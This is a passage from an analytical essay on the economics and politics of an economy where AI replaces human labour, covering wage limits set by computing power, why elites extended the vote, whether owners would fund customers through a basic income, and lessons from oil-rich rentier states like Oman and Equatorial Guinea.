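In the formula, *Y* is output, *Q* is the economy's computing power, *C* is the extra computing power needed to replace all human labour, and *A* is the output from one unit of computing power. People and machines used to multiply each other's output, as the worker and the bulldozer did, but here human labour only adds to the supply of computing power. A worker's wage settles at *A* times the computing power that the worker saves, which is the general form of the limit on the seamstress's wage. Workers in accessory jobs that nobody bothers to automate earn even less than automating those jobs would cost, because too many people can do them.

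Labour's share of income can be no larger than *C* divided by *Q + C*, so it approaches zero as computing power grows. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, and that the world's computers could eventually perform 10^54. Eight billion brains would be a tiny fraction of that. But this limit is far away. Restrepo puts today's total at 10^21, or between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains. The comparison is crude, but it suggests that computing power could stay scarce, and human work valuable, for some time after AI can do everything in principle.

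### When the wage would not be enough to live on

Restrepo also proves a more hopeful result, that total wages after this change would be higher than in an economy without AI. People could always set up a zone without AI and work as they did before. The seamstress could sew for a farmer and a builder who fed and housed her in return, and none of them would have to accept the robot's price. They would work in the AI economy only if it paid at least as well. Their money might also buy more, because the robots that pushed the seamstress's wage down to 4 dollars would have made most goods cheaper.

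The result applies only to the total, so some workers could still lose. It also fails, as Restrepo says, if the AI economy uses up a limited resource that human workers need too. Suppose demand from data centres raises the cost of the land and energy behind the seamstress's food, room and heating to 6 dollars for each hour she works. On a wage of 4 dollars an hour, she could not afford them, however cheap clothes and medicines had become. She also could not retreat to a zone without AI unless she and her neighbours already owned the land.

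Restrepo treats this exception as a limit on the argument but still concludes that AI can do little to make workers less valuable as a group. But food and housing both require land and energy, so the exception could cover what people most need to stay alive. Whether wages would support ordinary people would then depend on how much land and energy the machines used and who owned the rest.

Wages could also fall suddenly during the transition. If computing power is the main constraint, automation spreads gradually and workers have time to move to other tasks. If the constraint is knowing how to automate each job, the computing power is already available when someone finds out how, and wages in that job can drop at once. The people whose jobs took longest to automate would earn very high wages until then. Restrepo points out that who they were would be largely luck, since nobody can know in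 advance which automation experiments will fail.

Some customers will want a human therapist or teacher even if a machine is better. Restrepo doubts that such preferences would survive competition from a tireless system with all the skill of the best therapists. The preferences also create jobs only if customers can pay, and Drago and Laine doubt that they could. Most parents would like a person to teach their children, but schools need funding, and the state would no longer earn anything from educating future workers.

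In the end state Restrepo describes, "if tomorrow half the population stopped working, no one would notice." Strikes would then have no power, even if everyone still had a job.

### Why elites gave people the vote

Strikes are only one source of political power. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the rich men who governed nineteenth-century Europe feared revolution, and that giving the vote to people who would then tax them was their only believable way of promising to share their wealth.

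In one model, a rich minority governs a poor majority. The poor can seize the country's capital, although the fighting would destroy some of it. In many years they are too disorganised to try. When they are organised enough, the elite has two ways to calm them. It can hand over money, but the poor know it will stop paying once the danger has passed. Or it can give them the vote, which is permanent in the model. The poor majority then sets taxes every year, even in years when it could not organise a revolt.

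As an invented example, suppose redistribution is worth 10 a year to a poor person, and each future year counts for 90 per cent as much as the year before it. The vote, which brings redistribution every year, is then worth 100. If the elite pays only in dangerous years, the payments are worth 19 when one year in ten is dangerous and 82 when eight in ten are. A person who expected to gain 50 from a revolution would accept the payments in the second case, but would need the vote in the first. With these numbers, the elite has to give up its monopoly on power if fewer than about 44 per cent of years are dangerous.

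An occasional threat of revolution can win people more than a constant one. Acemoglu and Robinson use this idea to explain why Britain and France extended the vote while Germany, which had a stronger labour movement and the largest left-wing party in Europe, introduced a welfare state but remained an oligarchy. In their view, the German elite's promises were believable because the threat never went away. Germany became a full democracy only in 1919, after military defeat had brought it close to revolution.

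The British evidence fits quite well. The Reform Act of 1832 followed two decades of riots. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced it, said he opposed universal suffrage and was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow", though he had good reason to talk about revolution because he needed the votes of frightened landowners. Rioters filled Hyde Park in July 1866, and the following year Parliament almost doubled the electorate, from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to almost 19 per cent in 1927. Inequality had been growing, but it fell sharply between 1871 and 1901, partly because of redistribution and partly because more workers had skills.

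Acemoglu and Robinson consider three other explanations: the elite's values changed, rival factions wanted new supporters, or the middle class pushed for reform. They accept that all three probably contributed, especially to votes for women, and they call the American evidence more mixed. They posted a correction to the paper in 2018. If fear accounted for a large part of what elites conceded, though not all of it, removing that fear would weaken an important protection.

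Suppose, for illustration, that owners hold wealth of 100 and face a 20 per cent chance of losing everything. Their expected loss is 20, so they would concede up to 20 to remove the danger. If guards costing 2 could cut the chance to 1 per cent, owners who cared only about money would hire them and then concede at most 1. Owners would concede more than these amounts if they were nervous about the risk, and less if the concession left some of the danger in place.

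Carvalho expects AI to lower the threat in two ways. Riots and strikes used to stop production as well as endanger the rich, but machines would keep producing through both. Surveillance and automated force could also make revolt much harder. Whether the threat falls depends on the second change, because the poor in Acemoglu and Robinson's model threaten to seize capital rather than stop working, and people without jobs can still seize it. Greater inequality makes them more likely to try, because there is more to take. If machines replaced clerks and drivers before they could replace soldiers and police, owners might have to concede more for a while.

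### Rights that people keep when they stop working

Law, democracy and rights do not depend only on who owns what. *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* points out that owners' titles depend on the state. A parliament that answered to voters could tax the machines heavily or take them into public ownership, even if it no longer needed any workers. Some democracies have lived on oil money without losing their institutions, which is evidence for this objection.

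People who do no paid work also keep their rights today. A retired bus driver has the same vote as a working one, and few politicians would dare to cut her pension. Carvalho himself writes that the welfare state cannot be dismantled, although he considers it unaffordable. He asks readers to imagine the political consequences of ending Social Security, the American state pension. If nearly everyone lost their jobs, nearly all voters would be people without work.

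But pensioners live in a society that still depends on human work. The people who pay for pensions expect to grow old themselves, and many have parents who depend on the money. The state also needs these taxpayers' cooperation. Pensioners show that people can keep their rights after they stop being useful, as long as the state depends on others who want to protect those rights. In a fully automated economy, there would be no working majority to defend the people on public support.

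Acemoglu and Robinson assume that nobody can take the vote back once it has been granted, so their model can't show whether it would survive. They argue that excluding people becomes difficult once political parties have formed. That difficulty has largely come from human resistance. Anyone trying to overturn an election has to win over or replace enough of the officials, judges and soldiers who could refuse to help. Drago and Laine expect AI to take over work in the army and the bureaucracy as well as in the economy. An election could then go ahead as usual, but whoever controlled the AI might be able to ignore the result.

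This argument shows that votes are not enough by themselves, but it does not show that institutions are unimportant. If voters, courts and parliaments still controlled the machines that enforce the law, ordinary people could be politically safe even if their work had no economic value. Krugman argues that AI would probably have done limited damage in the 1950s or 1960s, when American wealth and political influence were less concentrated. He is much less confident about the United States today, where he says wealth is far more concentrated than in the Gilded Age of the late nineteenth century. In his view, the outcome depends partly on the condition of democratic institutions before the machines arrive.

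### Unemployed lawyers

Turchin thinks the attempt to replace educated workers could cause an upheaval. Horses had no social power, so they could not resist being replaced. American men without college degrees had some, and they have fared better than horses but worse than other Americans. Their real wages have stagnated since the late 1970s, and their life expectancy has more recently fallen. Turchin attributes much of the wage stagnation to the decline of unions and labour standards, and less of it to technology. People can therefore lose bargaining power long before machines can do their jobs.

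Turchin thinks poor people's anger alone seldom brings down a government, because a revolution also needs organisers. These usually come from what he calls counter-elites, ambitious and educated people who cannot find the positions they expected. Generative AI threatens this group. Turchin worries most about lawyers, a profession that produced Robespierre, Lenin and Castro, as well as Lincoln and Gandhi. The number of lawyers per thousand people in the United States rose from 1.5 in 1970 to 4 by 2010. Starting salaries had already split into two groups, with about a quarter of new graduates earning around 190,000 dollars and about half earning around 60,000, and many of them owed 160,000 dollars or more for their training. Turchin cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44 per cent of legal work.

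The bank's figure measures tasks that machines might do, not how many lawyers will lose their jobs. Societies have also often produced too many graduates without a revolution. In reply to a reader, Turchin agreed that the number of Americans in the age group most likely to rebel is falling, though he doesn't consider age the most important cause of unrest. Still, his argument weakens the idea that workers would be replaced without unrest. Surgeons, lawyers and software engineers who lost their incomes within the same few years would have savings, contacts and experience of running things, and they would know how to bring a lawsuit or found a political party.

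Turchin expects this shock to last about a decade, and thinks societies will probably adapt after that. In the scenarios here, that decade might be the last in which organised people could threaten the owners. Counter-elites tend to want positions for themselves, so a movement of displaced professionals might settle for shares and offices while everyone else stayed powerless. Even if a leader negotiated for the whole population, the owners could do what Acemoglu and Robinson's model warns of, and promise generous payments while crowds were in the streets, then stop paying once revolt was no longer possible.

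## Whether owners would still need customers

Owners who no longer feared a revolt might still want to sell things, and people without money cannot buy them. So a common reply to the scenarios is that the rich would have to make sure everyone else had money to spend. In *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?*, Reich (2026) asks people who work on AI in the San Francisco Bay Area who will buy their products once AI has destroyed millions of jobs, and finds that they have no answer. Rushkoff (2025) notes in *When AIs become consumers* that even Henry Ford understood that his workers had to earn enough to buy a Ford.

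This reply assumes both that the economy would shrink without mass consumers and that owners would pay to prevent it. Even if the economy did shrink, the owners might have no reason to give people money to spend.

### An economy with few buyers

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, aleximas imagines an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Each owner eats 10 of each a day and wants no more. When machines take over the fishing and harvesting, the workers earn nothing and buy nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 items a day, but the island now produces only the 200 that the owners eat. Output has collapsed, but the owners eat as well as they did when the workers were still buying food.

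The essay also gives a numerical example in which workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20. If labour's share of income falls from 60 to 5 per cent while prices fall by 30 per cent, output drops from 100 to about 52. aleximas doubts that output would shrink, because labour's share would have to fall a very long way, the rich keep finding new things to want, and governments would probably step in. The first reason is weak here, since the scenarios assume such a fall. The second is stronger, because owners who have all the coconuts they can eat might still spend any amount on a longer life.

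Owners can also invest what they don't consume. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) models an economy in which automation moves income from workers, who spend all of it, to capitalists, who save much of theirs. This causes a slump if the central bank does nothing, but if it keeps interest rates low enough, firms invest more and the economy booms instead. Inflation may rise at first, however, and rates may later reach zero, where the central bank can't cut them further. Fornaro and Wolf recommend supporting the central bank with employment subsidies and cuts in labour taxes. Those measures can raise workers' incomes only while firms still employ them.

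Bivens, of the Economic Policy Institute, describes two ways AI could already be holding up American spending, neither of which depends on broad wage growth. Companies are investing heavily in data centres and equipment, and people whose shares have risen are spending some of the gain.

Workers' savings fund some investment, so automation that cut wages too quickly could run short of funds. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) uses "breakaway" for the point at which savings from machines' earnings can pay for further automation without workers' savings. More automation can bring an economy closer to this point even if it lowers output slightly, because it shifts income towards machines and the savings they generate. A far-sighted investor would also start relying less on workers' savings while they were still useful. The model leaves out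 the risk of too few buyers, but it suggests that owners' need for workers' savings would also be temporary.

### Which owners would pay for customers

In *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (2025), Gilles Saint-Paul, an economist at the Paris School of Economics, assumes that the owners hold all political power and asks whether any of them would choose to support the public in order to profit from selling to it.

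In his model, everyone buys goods in order of need, starting with bread, then perhaps heating, shoes, a telephone and a holiday, until their money runs out. Each good has one owner, who controls a modern, cheap way of making it. Anyone can make the good by an older, more expensive method, so the owner cannot charge more than that method costs. The owner charges exactly that much and keeps the difference between the two costs.

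In Saint-Paul's account, modern production before AI needs skilled workers, whose salaries create a middle class that can afford telephones and holidays. Once AI does the skilled work, everyone is left with the same income from unskilled ("raw") labour, and the market for the more expensive goods disappears. The owners of bread companies benefit because people still buy bread and it costs less to make, but the owners of holiday companies lose their customers.

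The owners could respond by taxing profits to pay everyone a basic income. People would spend it on goods further up the list, and the state could then tax the profits from those goods too. The owner who sells holidays would want a tax just high enough for people to afford a holiday, while the owner who sells bread would want no tax.

In the formulas, Saint-Paul numbers the goods in order of need on a continuous scale starting from zero, so there is a good 0.8 as well as a good 1.5. It is simplest to treat the whole population as one customer who buys one unit of each good.

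- *l* is people's income from raw labour.
- *cO* is the cost of making a good by the old method, and *cN* is the lower cost by the new one.
- *t* is the tax rate on profits.
- *z* is the basic income.
- *j*\* is the number of goods people can afford.

Every good sells for *cO*, so people with an income of *l* + *z* can afford this many:

*j*\* = (*l* + *z*) / *cO*

The owner of each good makes a profit of *cO* − *cN*, and the state takes the fraction *t* of it to pay for the basic income:

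*z* = *t* × (*cO* − *cN*) × *j*\*

Putting the second formula into the first gives the number of goods sold:

*j*\* = *l* / (*cO* × (1 − *t*) + *cN* × *t*)

Suppose that *l* is 1, *cO* is 1 and *cN* is 0.2. People can afford goods up to number 1 without a tax, and up to number 1.67 with a tax of 50 per cent. The tax has this effect because each 1 that people spend produces a profit of 0.8, and the state pays 0.4 of that back to them. They spend the 0.4 and get 0.16 back, and so on, until their total spending reaches 1.67.

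| Tax on profits | Goods sold (*j*\*) | Basic income (*z*) | Profit after tax on each good sold | All owners' profits after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 42% | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 1.67 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 83% | 3.00 | 2.00 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 5.00 | 4.00 | 0 | 0 |

The owner of good 0.8 already sells to everyone without a tax, so wants none. The owner of good 1.5 wants a tax of about 42 per cent, which raises that owner's profit from zero to 0.47. If this owner alone decided, everyone would receive a basic income of 0.5 because it would increase the owner's profit.

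If the state could not collect that much, the owner of good 1.5 might want to block AI instead. With a maximum tax of 30 per cent, for example, people could afford goods only up to number 1.32. Keeping AI out would preserve the skilled jobs and therefore the owner's customers. Saint-Paul calls this policy post-Fordism, after Ford's high wages.

### Why owners as a group would refuse

The last column of the table shows that the owners' combined profits fall as the basic income rises, which weakens the argument that owners would fund it to keep their customers. Each 1 they pay out comes back to them as sales of 1, but the goods cost 0.2 to make, so they lose 0.2. The owner of good 1.5 gains from the tax only because other owners pay most of it.

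In Saint-Paul's second version of the model, owners lobby by offering the government money for their preferred policies, and the government chooses the policy that attracts the most money. In the example, a tax of 42 per cent would cost the owners of necessities, the goods up to number 1, a total of 0.33, while the owners of goods between 1 and 1.5 would gain only 0.23. The owners of necessities can therefore outbid them, and Saint-Paul proves that with this lobbying the tax falls to zero.

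Popular pressure can turn the owners of necessities against AI. If they expected AI to bring a high tax that they couldn't prevent, they would pay to block AI, and skilled workers would keep their jobs. Owners might also value staying in business for its own sake. Those whom AI would ruin would then fight harder against it, and Saint-Paul shows that they could win, in which case people would keep their incomes because the owners had given up on replacing them.

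Saint-Paul deliberately leaves voters out of his analysis. He notes that a worker with the power to decide would choose a positive tax simply because it moves money from owners to workers. His results therefore do not rule out that a democracy would pay a basic income, but they show that owners' interest in having customers is less likely than votes to bring one about.

### When labour is worth nothing

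In this model, AI replaces only skilled staff. Production still needs raw labour, and people still earn *l*. Under the first condition of the scenarios, machines do the unskilled work too.

Saint-Paul doesn't examine the case where people earn nothing, but his formula implies that they couldn't buy anything, whatever the tax rate. The number of goods sold is proportional to *l*, the amount people earn. With a tax of 50 per cent, people who earn 1 can afford 1.67 goods, and people who earn 0.1 can afford 0.17. Even with a tax of 100 per cent, sales are five times *l*, which is still zero when people earn nothing. The tax falls on profits from selling to the public, so if the public has no money to begin with, there are no profits to tax.

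This inference from the model stretches it somewhat. Saint-Paul measures costs in units of labour, which would make little sense if labour were worthless. One would have to measure them in something still scarce, such as energy, and *l* would then stand for people's income from sources other than the basic income. The result would be the same for people who owned nothing scarce, and the price of machines would still cap the wages of anyone with a job.

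A state could avoid the problem by taxing land or energy instead of sales. People would then have money and businesses would have customers. But the owners as a group would be giving away energy to get part of it back, so they would need some other reason to agree.

Owners' motive to sell to ordinary people might also fade slowly. People who lost their wages would still have savings, pensions and houses, and firms would compete for that money while it lasted. Carvalho expects the average person to matter only as a consumer at this stage, and only until the money is gone. A retired couple with a paid-off house could be good customers for twenty years, but their daughter, who rents and has never had a job, might run out of money within weeks.

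### Leaving it to the other owners

Even if all owners would be better off with prosperous customers, each would prefer that the others pay to keep them prosperous. *Four Futures* raises this problem in describing rentism, a society whose economy runs on licence fees. Taxing profits and giving the money to consumers would keep the fees coming in. But any one company would receive its fees whether or not it paid the tax, so each would resist it. Frase considers printing money instead, but owners would pay indirectly through inflation, so they would resist that too. Lending people the money would work only until they could not repay it.

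*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) analyzes a similar problem for firms deciding whether to replace their staff. Suppose seven firms compete in one market, and a task costs 100 dollars if a worker does it and 30 dollars if AI does it. A dismissed worker loses 100 dollars of income but makes up 30 dollars from other sources. The worker spends half of any income on these firms' goods, so together the firms lose 35 dollars in sales. The firm that dismisses the worker saves 70 dollars and bears only a seventh of the lost sales, or 5 dollars.

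Some tasks are harder to automate than others, which limits how far the firms go. In one illustration by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, each of seven firms automates 65 per cent of its tasks, although all seven would make more profit if they all stopped at 35 per cent. Every firm can see this, but none has a reason to stop on its own. More competition makes the problem worse, because each firm then bears a smaller share of the damage it causes.

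A firm also would not choose to share its profits with workers to create customers. In the same example, a firm that gave away a dollar would get back about 7 cents in sales. A tax of 30 dollars on each automated task would reduce the firms' automation to 35 per cent, but a government would have to impose it.

If one person owned all seven firms, that owner would bear the whole loss in sales from each dismissal. The owner would automate less, but would still replace many workers, since each dismissal saves 70 dollars and loses only 35 in sales. The concentration of ownership that the scenarios assume would therefore solve the free-rider problem, but it would not make giving money away profitable, because each dollar given would bring back only 50 cents.

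These numbers are for a single industry whose customers are mostly workers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that if people find new work quickly enough, the effect may be too small to detect. They also show that owners' spending reduces it. In the example, if owners spent half their profits on the firms' goods, replacing workers would no longer reduce total sales.

### Doing without mass customers

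People sell things mainly to get money for other things they want. Carvalho describes how AI could let a rich family get those things without selling anything. Today a family might own a car factory, sell cars to the public, and use the profits to buy food and clothes and to pay cooks and gardeners. With advanced AI, it could convert the factory to make robots. The robots would do the housework, put up buildings, and grow food and cotton on the family's land, so the family would live as well as before without selling cars.

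Carvalho adds that such a household would be hard to tax. The family that sells cars pays tax on its company's profits, its own income, its employees' wages and much of what it buys. The family with robots makes no market transactions, so all of these taxes disappear. Gross domestic product, which mostly counts market transactions, could collapse while the family lived in luxury. However, a state with the power to collect could tax the land or the robots, both of which are hard to hide.

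Complete self-sufficiency seems unlikely, because a family might grow its own cotton but could hardly make its own advanced chips. Carvalho suggests that families might supply only some of their own needs. He also mentions a more extreme possibility, in which the new elite forms a club whose members trade critical resources only with one another. One member might supply chips, another copper and a third medicines.

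Frase asked why owners would bother selling to the public if machines could make them anything they wanted. One of his answers was that nobody would hold enough licences to meet all their own needs. The owner of the pattern for an apple cannot live on apples alone, and needs income to pay for everything else. This explains why owners would trade, but they could trade with one another, and would need the public only if it had something they wanted.

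Economies of scale are a better reason to think owners would still need customers. Some products are worth developing only for a very large market, and a few thousand families could not buy enough telephones or vaccines to cover the cost of inventing them. Owners might therefore lose some products if everyone else became too poor to buy them. But if AI did the research and robots built the factories, inventing things for a small market would become much cheaper. Chip makers might not need the public at all, since data centres could buy their chips.

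Rushkoff takes this last idea further and imagines AI systems as the new consumers. AI agents would earn digital currency by doing jobs for companies and spend it on the energy, memory and processing power those jobs require. In this scenario, technology companies would compete for trillions of AI customers and no longer care about a few billion human ones.

When an AI agent buys electricity to work for a company, the purchase is a cost of production, like diesel for a lorry. Somebody still has to want what the company produces, so Rushkoff's agents cannot replace consumers by themselves. They could keep an economy running if the owners wanted something that required endless production, such as larger armies, space travel or more machines.

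ralphmao, in *Beyond AI Taking Jobs*, makes the more general claim that human consumption is not essential to an economy, because companies could keep investing and selling to each other. Past booms of this kind have ended in crises when consumption failed to keep up, since investors had built factories in the hope of selling to the public. Owners who wanted the factories and machines for themselves would not have to worry about that.

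Owners might still want the public to have money for reasons that have little to do with selling goods. Frase observes that hedge fund managers who make a billion dollars in a year, far more than they could spend, still try to make more. He concludes that money is also a way of keeping score and having power over other people, and it serves both purposes less well if nobody else needs it. An owner with this motive might pay everyone an allowance and charge them for everything they used. People could afford food under this arrangement, but that doesn't settle whether they should accept it.

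Rushkoff thinks being discarded as workers and customers could set people free. If the rich lost interest in food and housing as investments, everyone else could share them as common resources and make what they needed for one another. He accepts that people would still have to compete with AI for energy. They would also need land, as would Restrepo's zone without AI, but the family in Carvalho's example is already using some land to grow cotton.

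## What happened to people in states that live on oil

Some governments, called rentier states, get much of their money from rents such as oil revenue instead of from taxes on their people. According to *The Intelligence Curse*, by Drago and Laine, oil supplies about 75 per cent of government revenue in Saudi Arabia and 30 per cent in Norway. The paper is named after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have poorer and less free populations than their wealth would suggest. No country runs on AI yet, so rentier states are the closest existing example of how rulers behave when they don't need ordinary people's taxes.

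### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

*From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s, when Sultan Qaboos took power in Oman and Teodoro Obiang took power in Equatorial Guinea, and each man ruled for decades.

| Deaths per 1,000 live births | Oman (child mortality) | Equatorial Guinea (infant mortality) |
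|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 159 | 263 |
| 2010 | 9 | 109 |
| Regional average | 32 (Middle East) | 89 (sub-Saharan Africa) |

Eibl and Hertog don't define the two measures. Child mortality usually means deaths before the age of five, and infant mortality means deaths before the age of one. If they used the terms this way, the real gap is wider than the table shows, because the figure for Equatorial Guinea leaves out children who died between one and five. But Oman had a long head start, since it earned oil money from the 1960s and Equatorial Guinea's boom began only in the 1990s. Even so, after some fifteen years of large revenues, Equatorial Guinea's infant mortality rate was still higher than the average for a much poorer region. The president's small entourage kept the oil money, and most people lived in abject poverty.

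Oman's own history is a cleaner comparison, because the policy changed while the country and its oil stayed the same. Qaboos's father, Sultan Said, refused to share the new wealth. He gave 75 per cent of his 1968 budget to defence, 1.3 per cent to health and 0.8 per cent to education. He thought schools would produce rebels, and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people."

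He still faced a rebellion, which began in the southern region of Dhofar in 1965. By 1968 its leaders were Marxists who wanted to overthrow the government of the whole country. In 1970 a second movement attacked the armed forces in the north, and Qaboos deposed his father with British support. Oman had 750 school pupils that June and 10,000 by the end of the year. The number of schools rose from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973. But in 1975 Qaboos was still spending 45 per cent of a much larger budget on defence and security.

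### Why threatened rulers paid

Eibl and Hertog expect rulers who live on oil to keep as much of the money as they can. Healthy, educated subjects add little to the revenue and may be harder to control. Rulers have reason to spend more on their subjects when an organised mass movement threatens to take over the central government. Relying on force alone is risky because soldiers may defect. With oil money, the ruler can pay for clinics as well as troops, whereas a poor government facing the same movement may have to choose between them. Separatist movements don't have this effect, because better clinics seldom satisfy people who want their own state.

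This explanation came from the case of Oman, so that case can't also be used to test it. Eibl and Hertog therefore looked at countries around the world from 1950 onwards, using expert ratings of how seriously mass movements threatened each government. For each country where a serious threat appeared, they combined data from countries without one to create a comparison case whose schooling or health care had followed a similar path until then. They attributed any later gap between the two to the threat.

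In oil-rich countries, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher in the 15 years after a non-separatist threat to the government appeared than it would otherwise have been. Access to health care and basic education also became more equal. Separatist threats brought no consistent improvement, nor did any kind of threat in countries without much oil. Repression rose after threats in every group of countries, so people who gained better services often faced harsher policing too.

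The test has weaknesses that matter for AI. It covers few countries, and rebellions do not break out at random. The result holds for left-wing movements but not for religious or fascist ones. It also disappears when Eibl and Hertog replace oil revenue with mineral revenue or foreign aid. Those sums are much smaller, but nobody can assume that the result would hold for revenue from AI. The method also cannot show that oil rulers who face no threat neglect their people more than other rulers do, a claim that Drago and Laine's argument depends on heavily.

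Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt could protect people from rulers with advanced AI. Like Carvalho, they expect machines to make revolt much harder, and they think a regime that had bought off its people could always return to repression. Oman is some evidence against the last point. Its leftist movements had almost disappeared by the late 1970s, yet the government kept providing generous services. But Eibl and Hertog say this was partly because cutting an established programme gives the opposition something to rally around. If machines made opposition hopeless, rulers would no longer have that reason to keep providing services.

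A ruler who fears violence may also have to pay a lot. Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, conclude that handing over a large share of oil wealth can prevent violence, while a small share can trigger it. They find that direct payments to people prevent conflict most effectively.

### Countries that were democratic before the oil

Norway shared its oil wealth without facing a revolution. Its state investment fund was worth more than $1.7 trillion when Drago and Laine wrote in 2025, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian. They quote the economist Steinar Holden, a former adviser to Norway's finance ministry, who doubts that other countries could easily copy Norway. When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had honest officials, reliable courts and a press that watched them.

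The political scientist Terry Lynn Karl adds that Norway was already wealthy, so its government felt no strong need for a new source of revenue. The government also continued to need its older sources. If oil provides about 30 per cent of the state's revenue, much of the other 70 per cent comes from people who work. Norway therefore shows that a good democracy can manage a windfall, but it is much weaker evidence about a democracy whose people no longer produce anything the state can tax.

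Drago and Laine cite *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) to show that democracy protects countries more generally. The paper examines the peak of discoveries, the year after which a country starts finding less oil, though Drago and Laine describe it as a study of what happens after a country discovers oil. Masi and Ricciuti expected rulers to tighten their control over the remaining oil at that point unless democratic institutions stopped them. Their main results cover 12 developing countries, so Norway is not among them.

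Like Eibl and Hertog, Masi and Ricciuti compared each country with an artificial twin. After the peak, the countries' democracy scores were on average 8 per cent lower than those of their twins. India and Colombia, the only two countries with high democracy scores before the peak, showed no significant change.

This is weak evidence for a general rule, because two countries are a small sample and Japan and Costa Rica make up 95 per cent of the mix that stands in for India. The other ten countries were all undemocratic to begin with. Vietnam, for example, stayed at −7 on a scale from −10 to +10, while its twin had climbed to about 6 thirty years after the peak. The results are mostly about dictatorships that survived, so they are little help in predicting what a large windfall would do to a democracy that was already weakening.

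*Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse* (Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu, 2026) examines about 950 Brazilian municipalities that receive royalties from offshore oil. A fixed formula based on location, population and oil prices sets the payments, so local politicians cannot influence the amount. The money helped incumbents win re-election, particularly where institutions such as courts, legislatures and auditors were weak. In those places, incumbents expanded public employment and spent more on administration and their own campaigns, and turnout rose.

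### Whether there is a resource curse at all

Researchers have argued for decades about whether oil has any of these effects. Part of the dispute is about economic growth. *Natural Resources and Economic Growth* (Havranek, Horvath and Zeynalov, 2016) reports that about 40 per cent of papers find that natural resources slow growth, 40 per cent find no effect and 20 per cent find that resources help. The evidence that resources slow growth looks weak after adjusting for differences in method and for journals' preference for striking results. *The Paradox of Plenty* (Dauvin and Guerreiro) finds that resources slow growth only in developing countries. For an economy that AI has made very rich, the dispute about oil's political effects matters more than the one about growth.

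Ross (2015) reviewed the research and judged the evidence robust that petroleum helps authoritarian regimes last longer. Haber and Menaldo (2011) had challenged that view in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* Using data going back to 1800, they found no general tendency for resource wealth to keep countries undemocratic. Most of the resource-dependent countries they examined had become more democratic over time.

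Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reply that countries without oil had democratised much faster. They also argue that most of those two centuries are irrelevant, because no country produced much oil per person before 1918, and until the 1970s a handful of foreign companies took most of the profits in developing countries. Then governments nationalised the industry and collected the money themselves. From 1940 to 1980, countries producing at least 100 dollars of oil per person a year became democratic at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, the other countries became democratic at more than twice the rate of the oil producers, or five times the rate if the threshold is 500 dollars. Lall, who used statistical methods to fill gaps in the data, also found that oil hindered democracy only after the nationalisations.

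That reply has not settled the matter. Smith and Waldner (2021), in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that the apparent curse reflects particular historical events in the Middle East and North Africa, and that other researchers mistook them for a worldwide pattern. Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil "Rents" and Political Development*, think the field may be further from agreement than it was a decade earlier.

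The claim that oil makes ordinary people materially worse off is even harder to defend. Many studies that support it compare oil states with other countries of the same income, which, as Eibl and Hertog explain, makes oil states look worse than they should. Oil can raise a country's average income within a few years, while a country that reached the same income through industry has had decades to build schools and hospitals. It would be fairer to compare each oil state with how it would have fared without oil. *The Resource Curse Exorcised* (Smith, 2013) comes closer by following countries that became resource-rich after 1950. Their incomes and education levels rose and fewer infants died, but their democratic institutions weakened.

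So the record supports the fear that people will lose political power more than the fear that rulers will let them go hungry. Equatorial Guinea shows that rulers can neglect people even when there is plenty of money, but it is not typical.

### Where AI would be worse than oil

Oil brings a government money without making other people's work worthless. A farmer ignored by Equatorial Guinea's government can still grow cassava and sell it to a neighbour. Labour-replacing AI would give its owners a new income and take away most people's wages. People without their own land could therefore survive neglect by an oil state more easily than neglect by the owners of an automated economy.

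Oil rulers also need some people to run the wells, ports and ministries, even if many of the workers in the Gulf are migrants. Above all, they need soldiers. Qaboos had good reason to fear a revolt that his army might not defeat, and Eibl and Hertog explain why rulers pay for welfare partly by the risk that soldiers will defect. An army of obedient machines would remove that risk. If their explanation is right, Oman's people got their schools because they could threaten the ruler, and AI could take that power away.

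Oil states seem to become more democratic as their oil runs out. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, followed 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Some of that improvement might have happened anyway, but after 15 years their democracy scores were about 9 percentage points higher than the general trend among these oil producers would predict. Government revenue fell, protests increased and elections became more competitive. These countries remained much less democratic than those without oil.

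Production usually peaks long after discoveries do, so this does not contradict Masi and Ricciuti. Rulers may tighten their control while the money is still coming in and lose it when the money runs short. Money from AI would not obviously run short in the same way. Chips wear out, but their owners can make more, and Drago and Laine expect AI to keep improving. They point out that oil states have a long-term reason to develop other industries, as Saudi Arabia is trying to do, and that a state living on AI would have much less reason to.

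Finally, oil states operate in a world that still needs human labour. They sell their oil to foreign economies full of workers and drivers. The income lets rulers depend less on their own people, but it also gives foreign buyers some influence, because they can impose sanctions or attach conditions. An economy that supplied itself would be harder to pressure. Some people in oil states can also leave and find work abroad. If AI had replaced workers everywhere, emigrants would have no jobs to go to, and few governments would have an economic reason to let them in.

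### Where AI might be better

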